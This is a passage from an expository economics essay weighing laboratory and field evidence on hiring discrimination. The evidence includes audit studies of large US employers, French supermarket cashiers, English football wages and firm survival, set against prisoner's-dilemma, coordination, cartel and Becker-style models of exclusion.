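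Participants in both settings chose their own group less often as doing so became more expensive, which gives Becker's theory some support. But when the best offers from the two groups were equally good, 88% of buyers in the market chose their own group. Roughly the same tie-breaking preference produced a large wage gap in Lang and colleagues' model. A market may therefore stop people from paying to discriminate without stopping them from discriminating when it costs nothing.

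### What people believe about discrimination

Learning the theory of statistical discrimination may make people discriminate. Tilcsik (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and the Rationalization of Stereotypes*, ran a survey experiment with more than 2,000 people who had worked as managers. Those who read about the theory became more convinced that stereotypes are accurate and more accepting of their use. They also discriminated more between men and women in a simulated hiring decision. Reading a criticism of the theory weakened these effects.

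This gives some support to William Spriggs's complaint that the concept makes bigoted beliefs look respectable. It also suggests how employers might form a low opinion of a group, which can then start a bad equilibrium. But the experiment measured only immediate reactions to a text, and nobody was hired as a result of the participants' decisions.

O'Leary studies what applicants believe. In a representative American survey, O'Leary found that people overestimate how much discrimination comes from prejudice.

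O'Leary designed an experiment at the University of Nottingham to test whether applicants make the same mistake. Each participant has a productivity value and can either take it as payment or apply for one of three jobs that pay 90 tokens. Unsuccessful applicants get nothing. A robot does the hiring, and participants guess which of two robots it is. One marks green applicants down by 90 points. The other only estimates each applicant's productivity, partly from information about the applicants of each colour. O'Leary always uses the second, unprejudiced robot.

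If green participants expect rejection, only those with little to lose will apply. In the model's discriminatory equilibrium, green participants apply only if their value is 1 or less, while purple participants apply if theirs is 58 or less. The unprejudiced robot then has good reason to prefer purple applicants, so participants may mistake it for the prejudiced one. Participants who blame prejudice may see less point in applying, and O'Leary expects them to pay less for a temporary quota.

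O'Leary predicts that participants will make this mistake. The plan's abstract states this as fact, but the plan is dated 14 November 2025, three days before the first session was due.

### How far the laboratory resembles hiring

The most basic limit of these experiments is that the experimenter chooses the payoffs. Dianat and colleagues, for example, gave firms the payoffs of a coordination game. Such an experiment can show how people behave in a given game, but not which game real employers are playing. None of the hiring experiments described here gave employers the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so none directly tests whether employers would exclude a group in one. Dickinson and colleagues come closest to measuring the payoffs, because workers decided how much effort to make and how much to destroy, but the experimenters still decided that 1 unit could destroy 5.

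Experiments with invented groups can show that discrimination may arise from the hiring game itself. Employers have no prior dislike of purple workers, so if they discriminate against them, the cause must lie in the game. Dickinson and colleagues report that Tom Lane's analysis of many experiments found relatively strong discrimination between artificial groups, even though these lack the long histories of real groups. Perhaps dividing people into two teams hints to them that the teams matter. The amount of discrimination in these games is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the labour market.

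The stakes were small. In Amsterdam, an employer who ignored colour gave up less than five euro cents each time two applicants had good results. In Rennes, it cost 20 cents to destroy a euro of someone else's pay. Fewer people might insist on fairness or revenge if it cost them a month's salary. These experiments are better evidence that such motives exist than of how much they would affect a firm's hiring.

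Laboratory experiments are also short, which could bias the results in either direction. Training lasts for one round, so a group can recover from a bad reputation in minutes, while recovery took 28 years in the example based on Kim and Loury's model. The relapse after Dianat and colleagues' subsidies is more worrying because purple workers could have changed their record almost at once. But ten rounds give an employer little chance to learn, and a real policy may last for decades.

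The firms in these experiments also could not go bankrupt, expand or face a new competitor. Becker's followers expect competition to work through those events, so the 7% in Hamburg shows how individual buyers respond to prices but not whether discriminating firms would survive.

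## Field evidence on whether employers judge groups accurately

In a prisoner's dilemma, each employer correctly believes that excluding a group is profitable. Real employers may misjudge a group's workers and lose money by turning them away. Several economists have looked for such mistakes in hiring and in workplaces.

### Fictitious applications to 108 companies

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 108 very large American companies, starting in late 2019. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, so that a single manager or town couldn't determine the company's result. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively black name and one with a distinctively white name, and most vacancies received eight applications. A computer assigned schooling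 and work histories at random. The researchers then counted how many applicants each employer tried to contact within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with black names, so a white name raised the chance of hearing back by 9%. Kline and colleagues cite an analysis of other recent American experiments that found a larger gap, with white applicants typically receiving 36% more callbacks. They suggest that very large employers may discriminate less.

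Companies differed widely, even after Kline and colleagues allowed for chance. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares they report and the average gap of 2.1 percentage points.

| Companies, ranked by racial gap | Share of the contacts that black applicants lost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most discriminatory fifth | 46% | 4.8 points |
| Middle three-fifths | about 49% | 1.7 points |
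| Least discriminatory fifth | less than 5% | about 0.5 points at most |

In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) later graded 97 of the companies. The five with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade had very small gaps.

Discrimination extended beyond the worst companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that at least 61% of the 108 companies discriminated against black applicants, or at least 40% on more cautious assumptions. Their data are also consistent with every company favouring white names at least slightly.

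### Why the differences between companies matter

Kline and colleagues found large differences in how much companies discriminated, which neither the state nor the job title could explain. If excluding a group is profitable for every employer, whatever the others do, companies that hire similar people for similar jobs should exclude it to a similar extent. So either some of these companies are giving up profit, or exclusion is profitable for only some of them.

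The variation between companies could still fit a prisoner's dilemma if their hiring costs differ. As in the earlier two-employer example, employers who could judge applicants at low cost would do so out of self-interest, and the dilemma would exist only among those with high costs. Industry explains about half of the variation. The gap averaged 4.0 points at eight companies that sell or service cars and 1.0 point at five banks and credit companies. But costs would also have to differ a good deal within industries to explain the other half.

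It is also hard to see what the high cost would be at this stage of hiring. The companies already had each applicant's schooling and work history, so they could have ignored the names for free. At worst, a company that was right to expect less of black applicants would have wasted a few more interviews.

The best predictor of a small gap was centralized hiring, which Kline and colleagues measured by how few phone numbers a company used to contact applicants. They suggest that such companies rely more on rules and less on individual recruiters' judgement. This is only a correlation, but if exclusion were a profitable company policy, one would expect the opposite, since a head office could enforce it more consistently than scattered recruiters could.

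Prejudiced customers could still put two rival shops in a prisoner's dilemma. Racial gaps were larger in industries that deal with the public, such as car sales and restaurants, which is consistent with this. But a shop that discriminated only to keep its customers would have little reason to reject black applicants for the stockroom, and within companies the gap was not reliably larger for jobs that involved customers.

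The differences also fit poorly with Coate and Loury's model, in which all employers share the same beliefs and so set the same cutoff for a group. They fit better with Becker's theory, in which employers differ in prejudice, or Lepage's, in which employers differ in their luck with early hires.

Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but the gap between the sexes varied more from company to company than the racial gap did. Clothing companies favoured women by 6.1 percentage points, while two wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by 3.4. Kline and colleagues suggest that job seekers may know which industries prefer which sex and can avoid those that prefer the other sex, as workers avoid discriminatory employers in Becker's model. Black applicants probably find it harder to tell which companies will reject them, so they waste more applications, as in Black's model.

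The experiment covers only entry-level jobs and the first response from an employer. It also cannot show whether the companies were right about the applicants they ignored, because the applicants were fictitious and never did any work.

### How a manager's bias can lower performance

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, followed 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. They could measure the cashiers' work directly because the tills record how fast each cashier scans. About 28% of the cashiers had North African or sub-Saharan African names, and the researchers classed them as minority workers.

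New cashiers couldn't ask for particular shifts. A computer program assigned their hours to match expected demand, so each cashier worked with different managers on different days and couldn't choose which managers. Glover and colleagues checked that minority cashiers didn't work with biased managers at unusually busy times or on unusually long shifts.

They measured bias with an implicit association test, in which managers sorted names and words such as "reliable" and "incompetent" as quickly as they could. Managers count as biased if they sort faster when North African names share a side of the screen with words for bad workers. Two-thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe bias. The table shows how minority cashiers' work changed, relative to other cashiers' work, under a manager whose score was one standard deviation more biased.

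| | Average for all new cashiers | Change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absences | 1.6% of shifts | 1 percentage point more |
| Time worked, compared with the schedule | almost exactly as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds more |

These estimates may understate the true effects, because the test is a noisy measure of bias. When people take it twice, their two scores have a correlation of only about 0.56. Glover and colleagues calculate that if the remaining variation in scores is random error, the true effects are about 1.8 times the estimates.

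The study compares the same cashier's work on different days, so it supports a different kind of self-fulfilling expectation from Coate and Loury's. In their model, workers who expect unfair treatment don't train. That may happen in France too, but a cashier's earlier training is the same whichever manager she works under. The difference in her work must come from what happens on the job, or from what she expects when she sees the manager's name on the schedule.

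Glover and colleagues think that biased managers avoided minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Open hostility doesn't seem to be the cause. In a later survey, minority cashiers didn't say that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks, and they said that these managers were less likely to make them clean, which cashiers usually consider the worst task. Minority cashiers were also slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered. This part of the evidence is weaker, since only half of the former cashiers answered the survey and the difference in memory was only marginally significant.

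The chain would not have seen the problem in its own records. Glover and colleagues estimate that minority cashiers served about 165 customers a day and other cashiers 162, so the two groups looked equally good. But minority cashiers served about 176 on the few days when they had unbiased managers. Glover and colleagues infer that the chain expected minority applicants to do less well than others with the same qualifications, and so set a higher standard for them. Among the cashiers they surveyed, 16% of minority cashiers had more than a high school education, compared with 5% of the others.

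The chain's low expectations of minority cashiers were therefore accurate for its own stores, but only because of how its managers behaved. If minority cashiers had always worked as they did under unbiased managers, the new cashiers as a whole would have served about 2% more customers. This is not a prisoner's dilemma between employers, because the chain bears that loss itself and could keep the gain from fixing the problem.

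However, the chain had little reason to notice. Glover and colleagues found that average performance was no worse under biased managers, partly because most cashiers were not from the minority. Non-minority cashiers may have performed slightly better under these managers, although that difference could be due to chance.

### When employers are wrong about a group

An employer's low opinion of a group may also be false from the start. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) use the title phrase to mean unequal treatment based on mistaken beliefs about how groups differ. They reviewed the papers on discrimination that ten economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. About 62% distinguished between dislike of a group and beliefs about its productivity, but fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

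Economists who ignore mistaken beliefs can misjudge why an employer discriminates. Suppose an employer offers members of one group 10 less than equally qualified members of another, and the first group actually produces 4 less on average. An economist who assumes the employer knows this will blame the other 6 on dislike. But if the employer thinks the difference is 10, he has no dislike of the group, and if he thinks it is 12, he is favouring the group by 2. His offers are the same in all three cases, so the economist has to find out what he believes to tell them apart.

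Bohren and colleagues ran an online experiment in which some participants answered a set of questions and others, acting as employers, said how much they would pay to hire each of 20 of these workers. The employers saw each worker's nationality, sex and age, along with details such as favourite drinks, but not the worker's score. They offered less to Americans than to Indians and less to women than to men.

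Americans and Indians had done equally well, so the usual method would have indicated a dislike of Americans. But when Bohren and colleagues asked the employers, they said they expected Americans to do much worse. Once the researchers allowed for this mistake, any remaining preference was against Indians.

They then told the employers how each group had really performed and asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The employers changed their offers in the direction the facts implied. Bohren and colleagues suggest using this kind of correction to test motive, because people who hold a low opinion of a group as an excuse for disliking it probably won't change their behaviour when they learn the truth.

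A mistaken belief can make employers think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they aren't. Suppose an employer in the two-employer example thinks that judging the group's workers individually would cost him 3 and bring him a benefit of 2, but he has underestimated the workers and the benefit would really be 4. He would gain 1 by judging individually, whatever his rival did. Accurate information would be enough to persuade him to do so, without a subsidy or an agreement with his rival.

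Information doesn't always help the disfavoured group, though. In Bohren and colleagues' experiment, women trailed men by more than employers expected, so accurate information gave employers a reason to offer women even less. Information would also change nothing in Coate and Loury's low equilibrium, where employers correctly believe that few of the group's workers have trained. And the French supermarket chain would have learned little from its average figures for each group. It needed to compare minority cashiers' work under different managers.

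Even people with accurate information may use it badly. In a laboratory study, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2022) found that judging people partly by their group improved participants' accuracy less than it should have. Participants relied too much on their own impressions of individuals and then added crude biases about groups. Esponda and colleagues conclude that people could discriminate much less, without becoming less accurate, if they used information better. An employer who discriminates because of a real difference between groups may therefore still discriminate more than is profitable.

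One employer's mistakes can also mislead others. Onuchic describes a model by Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg in which evaluators rely partly on earlier evaluators' reports. If the later evaluators don't realize that some of those reports were biased, they pass the bias on. This is an externality between employers, but it comes from error rather than the pursuit of profit.

### Do employers learn?

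Employers should correct some of their mistakes as they watch people work. Phelps's formula shows how. Suppose two workers both have an ability of 60, but the employer thinks one worker's group averages 60 and the other's averages 50. As before, the variance of ability equals the variance of the error in one observation. After *n* observations of a worker, the employer gives the average of those observations a weight of *n*/(*n* + 1) and the group's mean a weight of 1/(*n* + 1).

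| Observations of each worker | Average estimate of the first worker | Average estimate of the second worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 58 |
| 9 | 60 | 59 |

The gap between these equally able workers shrinks with experience, whether or not the employer was right about the groups. Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, tested whether employers learn about workers' ability over time, using data on young American men who had taken an aptitude test. Employers generally didn't see the scores. As the men gained experience, their wages depended more on their scores and less on their schooling, which suggests that employers were discovering their ability. But Altonji and Pierret found little evidence that employers used race the way they used schooling to set wages.

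The wage gap between black and white men may even grow with age. Lang and Lehmann cite a study that found little racial difference in wages in early adulthood but a 14% gap by age 40, after allowing for test scores and other characteristics. If employers had begun with a low opinion of black workers and gradually corrected it, the gap should have narrowed. They warn that the study followed a single generation, so it can't separate the effect of ageing from changes in the labour market over the same years. They think the labour-market changes are the more likely cause.

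If the gap does grow with age, treatment at work might help explain it. Glover and colleagues point out that in other jobs, a manager who avoids minority workers might also train and advise them less. A supermarket cashier can scan at full speed again as soon as the manager changes, but someone who has missed years of training needs longer to catch up.

Later work suggests that what employers learn about workers after hiring them matters most for the less educated. *Beyond Signaling and Human Capital* (Peter Arcidiacono, Patrick Bayer and Aurel Hizmo, 2010) found that the wages of college graduates reflected their test scores from the start, while those of high school graduates did so only after years of work. Black high school graduates earned less than white ones with the same scores, but black college graduates did not. This fits the idea that employers use race to judge workers when they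 know little else about them.

All these wage studies cover only people whom employers hired, so they can't show whether employers escape the learning traps described earlier. Benson and Lepage's study of managers suggests that these traps do occur in practice.

### Rules that exclude people without anyone intending it

The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager object that economists overlook institutional discrimination, which they describe, in a passage Onuchic quotes, as the idea that "something other than individuals may discriminate by race". A company's rules or the law can also lead to unequal treatment, even if nobody who applies them is prejudiced or makes guesses about groups. Kline and colleagues mention a 2019 lawsuit in which a federal agency accused a trucking company of disadvantaging women by requiring applicants to take a physical test.

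Onuchic thinks economists' models of discriminatory norms and of deliberately unequal rules come closer to this idea but don't fully capture it. She also describes an attempt by Bohren, Peter Hull and Imas to measure discrimination more broadly, by separating direct from systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating people differently because of their group when everything else the employer sees is the same. Systemic discrimination comes from differences in what the employer sees, such as work experience, between people who are equally able to do the job.

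For example, suppose an employer considers only applicants with two years' experience. Among applicants able to do the job, 60% of white applicants but only 40% of black applicants have that experience, because other employers have refused to give them a first job. The employer contacts 50% of experienced white applicants and 45% of experienced black applicants. He therefore contacts 30% of the able white applicants and 18% of the able black ones, a gap of 12 points. If he kept his experience rule but ignored race, he would contact 50% of experienced black applicants, which is 20% of the able black applicants. Direct discrimination therefore accounts for 2 points of the gap and systemic discrimination for the other 10.

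Kline and colleagues gave black and white applicants similar work histories, so their experiment could detect only direct discrimination. The 9% gap they found may therefore greatly understate how much harder it is for a black applicant to get a job at these companies. Their title uses "systemic" in a different sense, the federal agency's, to mean a pattern of discrimination across a whole company.

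In the ten-employer example, employers would free ride by demanding experience. Kline and colleagues gave their fictitious applicants a work history, which someone who has never had a job doesn't have. An experiment like theirs could therefore find almost no discrimination in a market where employers were caught in this prisoner's dilemma.

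## Field evidence on who bears the cost

If employers are in a prisoner's dilemma, those who exclude a group should earn more than competitors who hire fairly, as the free riders did in the ten-employer example. In Becker's model, they should earn less. Data on earnings, wage bills and closures can therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

### What people pay to avoid a co-worker

For *The Price of Prejudice*, Hedegaard and Tyran (2014) hired 162 teenagers from secondary schools in Copenhagen to stuff envelopes for a real mailing. The teenagers didn't know they were in an experiment. In the first week each worked alone for 90 minutes and earned about €0.50 per letter. In the second week they worked in pairs and split the earnings.

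Before the second week, the researchers phoned some of the workers and offered each a choice of two partners, one with a Danish-sounding name and one with a Muslim-sounding name. They presented this as a choice between two days to make the purpose less obvious, and mentioned who would be working each day and how many letters that person had stuffed. The partner from outside the worker's own ethnic group was always faster.

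Of the 37 people who chose on these terms, 38% picked the slower partner from their own group, which cost them an average of €4.90, or 8% of their second-week earnings. Hedegaard and Tyran estimate that the share of choosers who would discriminate falls from 55% when it costs them €2.00 to 36% at €6.70 and 20% at €11.40. Choosers with Danish and Muslim names were about equally willing to pay to discriminate.

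Mixed pairs stuffed as many envelopes as other pairs whose members had been equally fast alone, and the researchers found no sign that pupils at similar schools expected mixed pairs to work worse together.

Other choosers heard only the two names. Workers with Danish names had averaged 116 letters and those with Muslim names 100, so anyone who knew this and cared only about money would have chosen the Danish name, but about half chose the Muslim name. Output was about 4% lower than it would have been if everyone had used accurate averages. Hedegaard and Tyran attribute at least 40% of this loss to dislike of the other group and at most a third to mistaken beliefs.

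The workers who made these choices paid for them with their own money. In a firm that pays by the hour, the employer would bear the cost of their preference instead, as in Becker's account of prejudiced co-workers. The sample was also small, and the American Economic Association's *Putting a price on prejudice* (2018) cautions that older people, or people in a more diverse country, might respond differently.

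### Do firms that discriminate close sooner?

*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2010) followed 29,935 firms that started up in Austria between 1978 and 2003. It had no direct measure of employers' prejudice, so it used the share of women in each firm's workforce at the end of the firm's first year, relative to the industry average. Women in Austria earned less than men, so an employer who avoided hiring them was probably paying more for labour.

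The quarter of firms with the lowest share of women closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a typical share. Firms with an unusually high share lasted about as long as typical ones. The 18-month figure is rough because Weber and Zulehner estimated that the low-share firms' closure rate was about a fifth higher and applied this to a median lifespan of 6.25 years, which includes many firms that were still open when the data ended.

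The effect was stronger among larger firms, which suggests that it wasn't due to chance, since small firms are more likely to end up with few women by chance. Firms with few women may also have used older technology, offered less part-time work or had worse managers. To account for such differences, Weber and Zulehner looked at firms that started when women made up a small share of all hires in their industry and region. These firms also seemed to close sooner, although some estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

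That check makes bad management a less likely explanation, but it also weakens the link with prejudice. An employer who hires mostly men because few women apply may not be prejudiced, yet seems to pay the same penalty. The results are better evidence that a mostly male workforce was expensive than that prejudice was the reason employers hired mostly men.

Firms that began with few women and survived for five years usually hired more women over that time. The later version of *Competition and Gender Prejudice* adds that competition within an industry makes firms with few women close sooner. Weber and Zulehner still don't expect competition to end discrimination. In their model, new prejudiced employers keep entering the market, so a wage gap remains even though the most prejudiced firms tend to fail.

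*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager 2016) uses a more direct measure of discrimination. In 2004, Pager and her colleagues sent teams of three young men with equivalent résumés, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply in person for jobs at businesses in New York. White applicants got a callback or a job offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and black applicants 15%.

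Pager later looked up 139 of these employers in a business database. She classed 33 as having discriminated against the black applicant. By 2010, 36% of those 33 had gone out of business, compared with 17% of the other 106. The gap remained when she allowed for each business's size, sales and industry.

These percentages correspond to about 12 closures among the 33 and 18 among the 106, so there would have been almost no difference if six more of the discriminating businesses had survived. The 2008 financial crisis also fell within the period and may have closed inefficient businesses that would have lasted longer in normal times.

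Pager warns that discrimination may be a sign of bad management rather than a cause of business failure. An employer who hires on a gut feeling may make investments the same way. If good managers can judge applicants cheaply and also run more profitable firms for other reasons, fair employers could outlast discriminators even though fair hiring costs them money. So the Austrian and New York results make a prisoner's dilemma less likely, but they don't rule it out.

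### English football clubs

Football clubs' performance is easier to measure than most employers' because their results are public. Stefan Szymanski used these results to test for discrimination at 39 English clubs between 1978 and 1993. If clubs paid players what their talent was worth, a club's wage bill should have predicted its league position, and the number of black players should have made no further difference. Szymanski found that clubs with more black players than average did better than their wage bills predicted, because they were paying less than other clubs for the same talent.

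Deschamps and de Sousa (2015), in *What European football reveals about wage discrimination*, extended this test. They compared a club with no black English players with one that had 3.7, the average in 1993. The club with none had to spend about £800,000 more, or 15% of the average wage bill, to get the same results.

That works out at about £216,000 per black player. The Independent reported a smaller figure from Szymanski's own work, about £70,000 per player at Premier League clubs. The size of the discount is therefore uncertain, but both estimates imply that a club lost money by avoiding black players.

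If prejudiced supporters had stayed away when black players were in the team, paying those players less might have made financial sense for a club. *Racial Discrimination in English football* (2000) tested this using attendance and revenue figures and found little evidence that supporters were the source of the discrimination.

It is harder to explain why rival clubs didn't bid up black players' wages. Deschamps and de Sousa attribute this to the transfer rules. Before December 1995, a club could demand a fee for a player even after his contract had ended, and quotas limited the number of foreign players. An underpaid player therefore had trouble moving to a club that would pay him fairly. The Bosman ruling then removed those fees and the quotas on players from the European Union.

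Deschamps and de Sousa found discrimination in the five years before the ruling and none in the five years after it. Before the ruling, black English players changed clubs less often than white players, and after it they changed clubs more often. A sudden improvement in attitudes is unlikely to explain this, since racist incidents continued at all levels of the game. There was also some evidence that black players from outside the European Union, who still needed work permits, remained underpaid. In their published paper, Deschamps and de Sousa (2021) conclude that wage discrimination disappeared only for players who had become freer to move.

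In football, prejudiced clubs were hurt by their own discrimination, and the clubs that hired black players profited from it for as long as those players couldn't easily leave. The black players lost the most. This is close to Becker's model, but with restrictions on player movement slowing competition.

Black players had less success in management after they stopped playing, even though players' pay was equal. *Racial Gaps in Managerial Career Advancement* (Hoey, Peeters and Szymanski, 2026) traced 4,770 former players and found that 11% of the black players reached top management positions, compared with 20% of the others. Black players were less likely to enter management, less likely to be promoted once there, and spent less time in senior posts. Clubs may find it harder to judge a candidate who has never managed than a player they can watch every week. These figures don't show whether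 clubs lose matches by passing over black candidates.

### Foreign firms in South Korea

Jordan Siegel, Lynn Pyun and B.Y. Cheon (2019) looked for employers who profited from other employers' discrimination. Local companies in South Korea employed few women as managers, which left many educated women available to other employers. Siegel and colleagues found that foreign multinationals that hired more women as managers in the 2000s were more profitable. In an early version of the study, they estimated that raising women's share of a firm's managers by ten percentage points raised its return on assets by about one percentage point.

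Causation could run the other way, since a profitable firm may find it easier to change whom it promotes. Multinationals that hire women may also be better managed in other ways.

If hiring women did raise profits, local firms were giving up money they could have earned without anyone else's cooperation. This does not fit a prisoner's dilemma, but it fits two other explanations. Korean employers may have disliked promoting women, as in Becker's model. Or they may have feared the disapproval of customers, colleagues and business partners, as in the models where people punish those who break a rule of exclusion. A foreign firm depends less on local approval, so it could break such a rule at less risk. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what happened to Korean firms that promoted women.

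### German firms that lost their Jewish managers

A government can also force firms to exclude people they would otherwise have employed. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) studies large German companies whose senior Jewish managers lost their positions after the Nazis took power in 1933. Share prices, dividends and returns on assets fell at these companies compared with others. The paper estimates that the expulsions reduced the total market value of firms listed in Berlin by about 1.8% of Germany's gross national product.

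The regime and its supporters might also have harmed these companies in other ways. But the losses were especially large where the expelled managers had been university graduates or had provided connections to other firms. This suggests the companies suffered because they could not find equally good replacements.

The estimate shows that excluding able people can be very expensive for an employer. It doesn't show whether employers who are free to choose gain or lose by excluding a group, because they can keep the people who would be hardest to replace. It also measures only shareholders' losses, which were trivial compared with what the managers and their families suffered.

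### Estimating the loss for a whole economy

Studies of individual firms leave out people who never trained for a job because they expected no one to hire them. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, tried to include them. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. Talent for medicine and law can't have changed that much in fifty years, so Hsieh and colleagues inferred that many talented women and black men had been working in other occupations in 1960.

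They measured the barriers with a model in which each person has a different talent for each occupation and picks the one that pays best. A barrier acts like a tax on what members of a group can earn in an occupation. In the model, a barrier to women in law reduces the number of women who become lawyers but not their average pay. The barrier lowers what each woman would earn as a lawyer, but a high barrier also deters all but the most talented women, which raises the average pay of those who remain. These two effects cancel exactly under the distribution of talent that Hsieh and colleagues assume.

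In a simplified version of the model, the share of their potential earnings that women keep in an occupation is

(women's share in the occupation / men's share)^(1/*θ*) × (women's average pay / men's average pay)

The shares are the proportions of all working women and all working men who are in the occupation. The number *θ* is high if people's talents for different occupations are similar, so that a small barrier makes many of them switch.

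Suppose 1% of women and 4% of men are lawyers, and women earn 80% of what men earn on average. If *θ* is 2, women keep 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of what they could earn as lawyers, so the barrier is equivalent to a 60% tax. If *θ* is 4, the equivalent tax is only 43%.

Hsieh and colleagues estimate that talent was put to better use because these barriers fell, and that this accounted for 20% to 40% of the growth in American market output per person between 1960 and 2010, depending on the version of the model.

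Only part of this concerns hiring. Hsieh and colleagues separate discrimination by employers from barriers to acquiring skills, such as bad schools or professional schools that turned women away. Employers' discrimination at a given time affects workers of every age, while poor schooling affects one generation for the rest of its working life. They found that the fall in barriers to acquiring skills contributed more to growth than the fall in employers' discrimination. Consistent with this, Lang and Lehmann cite evidence that differences in skill that predate employment explain much of the racial wage gap among young American men.

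The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- Each group has the same distribution of inborn talent for each occupation. If it doesn't, some of what looks like a barrier is a difference in talent.
- White men face no barriers, so the model measures every other group's barriers by comparison with theirs.
- Talent follows a particular mathematical distribution. The cancelling of the two effects on pay depends on this, and the size of the barriers depends on *θ*.
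- Differences in pay between occupations reveal people's preferences. If women simply disliked law, those who became lawyers would need extra pay to make up for it. Hsieh and colleagues attribute little of the growth to changing preferences.

The first assumption is more convincing for changes over time than for any single year. Even if men and women differed in their talent for some occupations, that could hardly explain why so many more women became lawyers within two generations.

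In a 2013 version of the paper, Hsieh and colleagues estimated that falling barriers had lowered white men's real wages by roughly 6%, by exposing them to more competition in the best-paid occupations, and had substantially raised other groups' wages. If so, the old barriers made the country much poorer, but removing them was not a Pareto improvement.

In Murali and Yang's 2025 model of the American labour market, a penalty large enough to drive out prejudiced firms would equalize black and white unemployment rates and greatly reduce the wage gap. But white workers would lose the extra jobs that those firms had offered only to them.

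### Was the United States in a bad equilibrium?

A large loss could also come from a coordination failure like the one in Coate and Loury's model. In *The Effect of Statistical Discrimination on Black-White Wage Inequality* (2003), Andrea Moro tested this by fitting a version of a model he developed with Peter Norman to American wage data. The model can have several equilibria under the same conditions, so he could check whether the economy had settled into one with more racial inequality than the others. He found that bad equilibrium selection had not worsened the wage gap in the later twentieth century.

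This counts against coordination failure as the main explanation of the American wage gap, but only if the model describes the labour market well. Lang and Lehmann judged in 2011 that models of this kind still had "little empirical content". Wages are also only part of the problem, since an economy could be in the best available equilibrium for wages but a bad one for hiring. Lang and Lehmann cite an estimate that black men earned about 27% less per year than white men of the same age with the same test scores, mostly because they worked fewer hours.

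### Why a large loss doesn't identify the game

The four games between two employers at the start all involve the same loss. The table adds up their payoffs. Most rows count only the employers, but the cartel row also includes the excluded workers.

| Game | Total if both exclude | Total if both judge individually | What the first employer to hire fairly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 2 | −1 |
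| Coordination | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Cartel | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| No dilemma | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The town loses 2 from exclusion in every row, so an economist could not tell from the total loss alone which game the employers were playing. In the last row exclusion would normally end by itself, but employers' prejudice or a law against hiring the group could keep it going, and the town would still lose 2.

The total also doesn't show who gains. Employers are better off under exclusion in the cartel row but not in the others. Hsieh and colleagues' estimate of 20% to 40% of growth is compatible with all four games.

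The last column is more informative, and studies of individual firms come closer to measuring it. In English football and South Korea, employers apparently gained by hiring people whom others avoided. In Austria and New York, employers who avoided such workers were more likely to fail. These findings fit the bottom two rows better than the top two.

A prisoner's dilemma also requires that rival employers benefit when one employer hires fairly, and none of these studies measured that. Football data could not have shown this benefit, because a club can rise in the league only if another falls. A better test would be to follow an industry in which one large employer began to train and hire an excluded group, and check whether its competitors' profits rose as they hired the people it had trained.

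## What happened when the rules changed

Changes in the law are another test of which game employers are playing, because employers in different games should react differently when a rule makes them all hire fairly and when that rule ends. The table uses the payoffs of the two employers at the start. In the last row, each employer's payoff also falls by 3 when he works with people he dislikes.

| | Each employer's gain from a rule that binds both | One employer's gain from excluding again after the rule ends |
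|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Coordination | 1 | −1 |
| Cartel | −1 | −1 |
| Prejudiced employers | −2 | 2 |

If hiring discrimination is a prisoner's dilemma, employers should welcome the rule and return to exclusion when it ends. If it is a coordination failure, a temporary rule should be enough to end exclusion permanently. Members of a cartel should oppose the rule, and exclusion should return only if they can again punish employers who hire fairly. Prejudiced employers should also oppose the rule and return to exclusion as soon as they can, so a relapse alone doesn't prove a prisoner's dilemma.

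These predictions assume that the payoffs stay the same while the rule is in force. But employers may learn to assess applicants more cheaply, or customers may get used to black staff. Fair hiring could then outlast the rule even if employers started in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Stores that feared losing white customers

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by hotels, restaurants and theatres (Title II) and by employers (Title VII). Title II concerned customers, not workers, but there are unusually good records of what business owners thought and did.

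According to Wright's *The Regional Economic Impact of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2015), most laws requiring segregation had disappeared by the 1960s, yet Southern businesses still turned black customers away. This counts against the view McAdams attributed to Cooter, that segregation depended on such laws, although the threat of violence remained. Wright thinks the owners' main motive was economic. In late 1959, civil rights activists asked two Nashville department store owners to start serving black customers, and the owners replied that they would lose more business than they gained.

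Wright reports in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* that downtown businesses believed segregation was profitable for all of them together as well as for each one, so they weren't only afraid of losing customers to each other. If they were right, they were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they already had the outcome they preferred.

Sit-ins and boycotts changed stores' incentives to stay segregated. Suppose two segregated stores each earn their usual profit. If both desegregate, some white customers stay home and each store's profit falls by 1. If only one desegregates, its profit falls by 3 and its rival's rises by 1. Protests then lower the profit of any store that stays segregated.

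| Cost of protests to a segregated store | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each store, if both desegregate | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Each store, if neither does | 0 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
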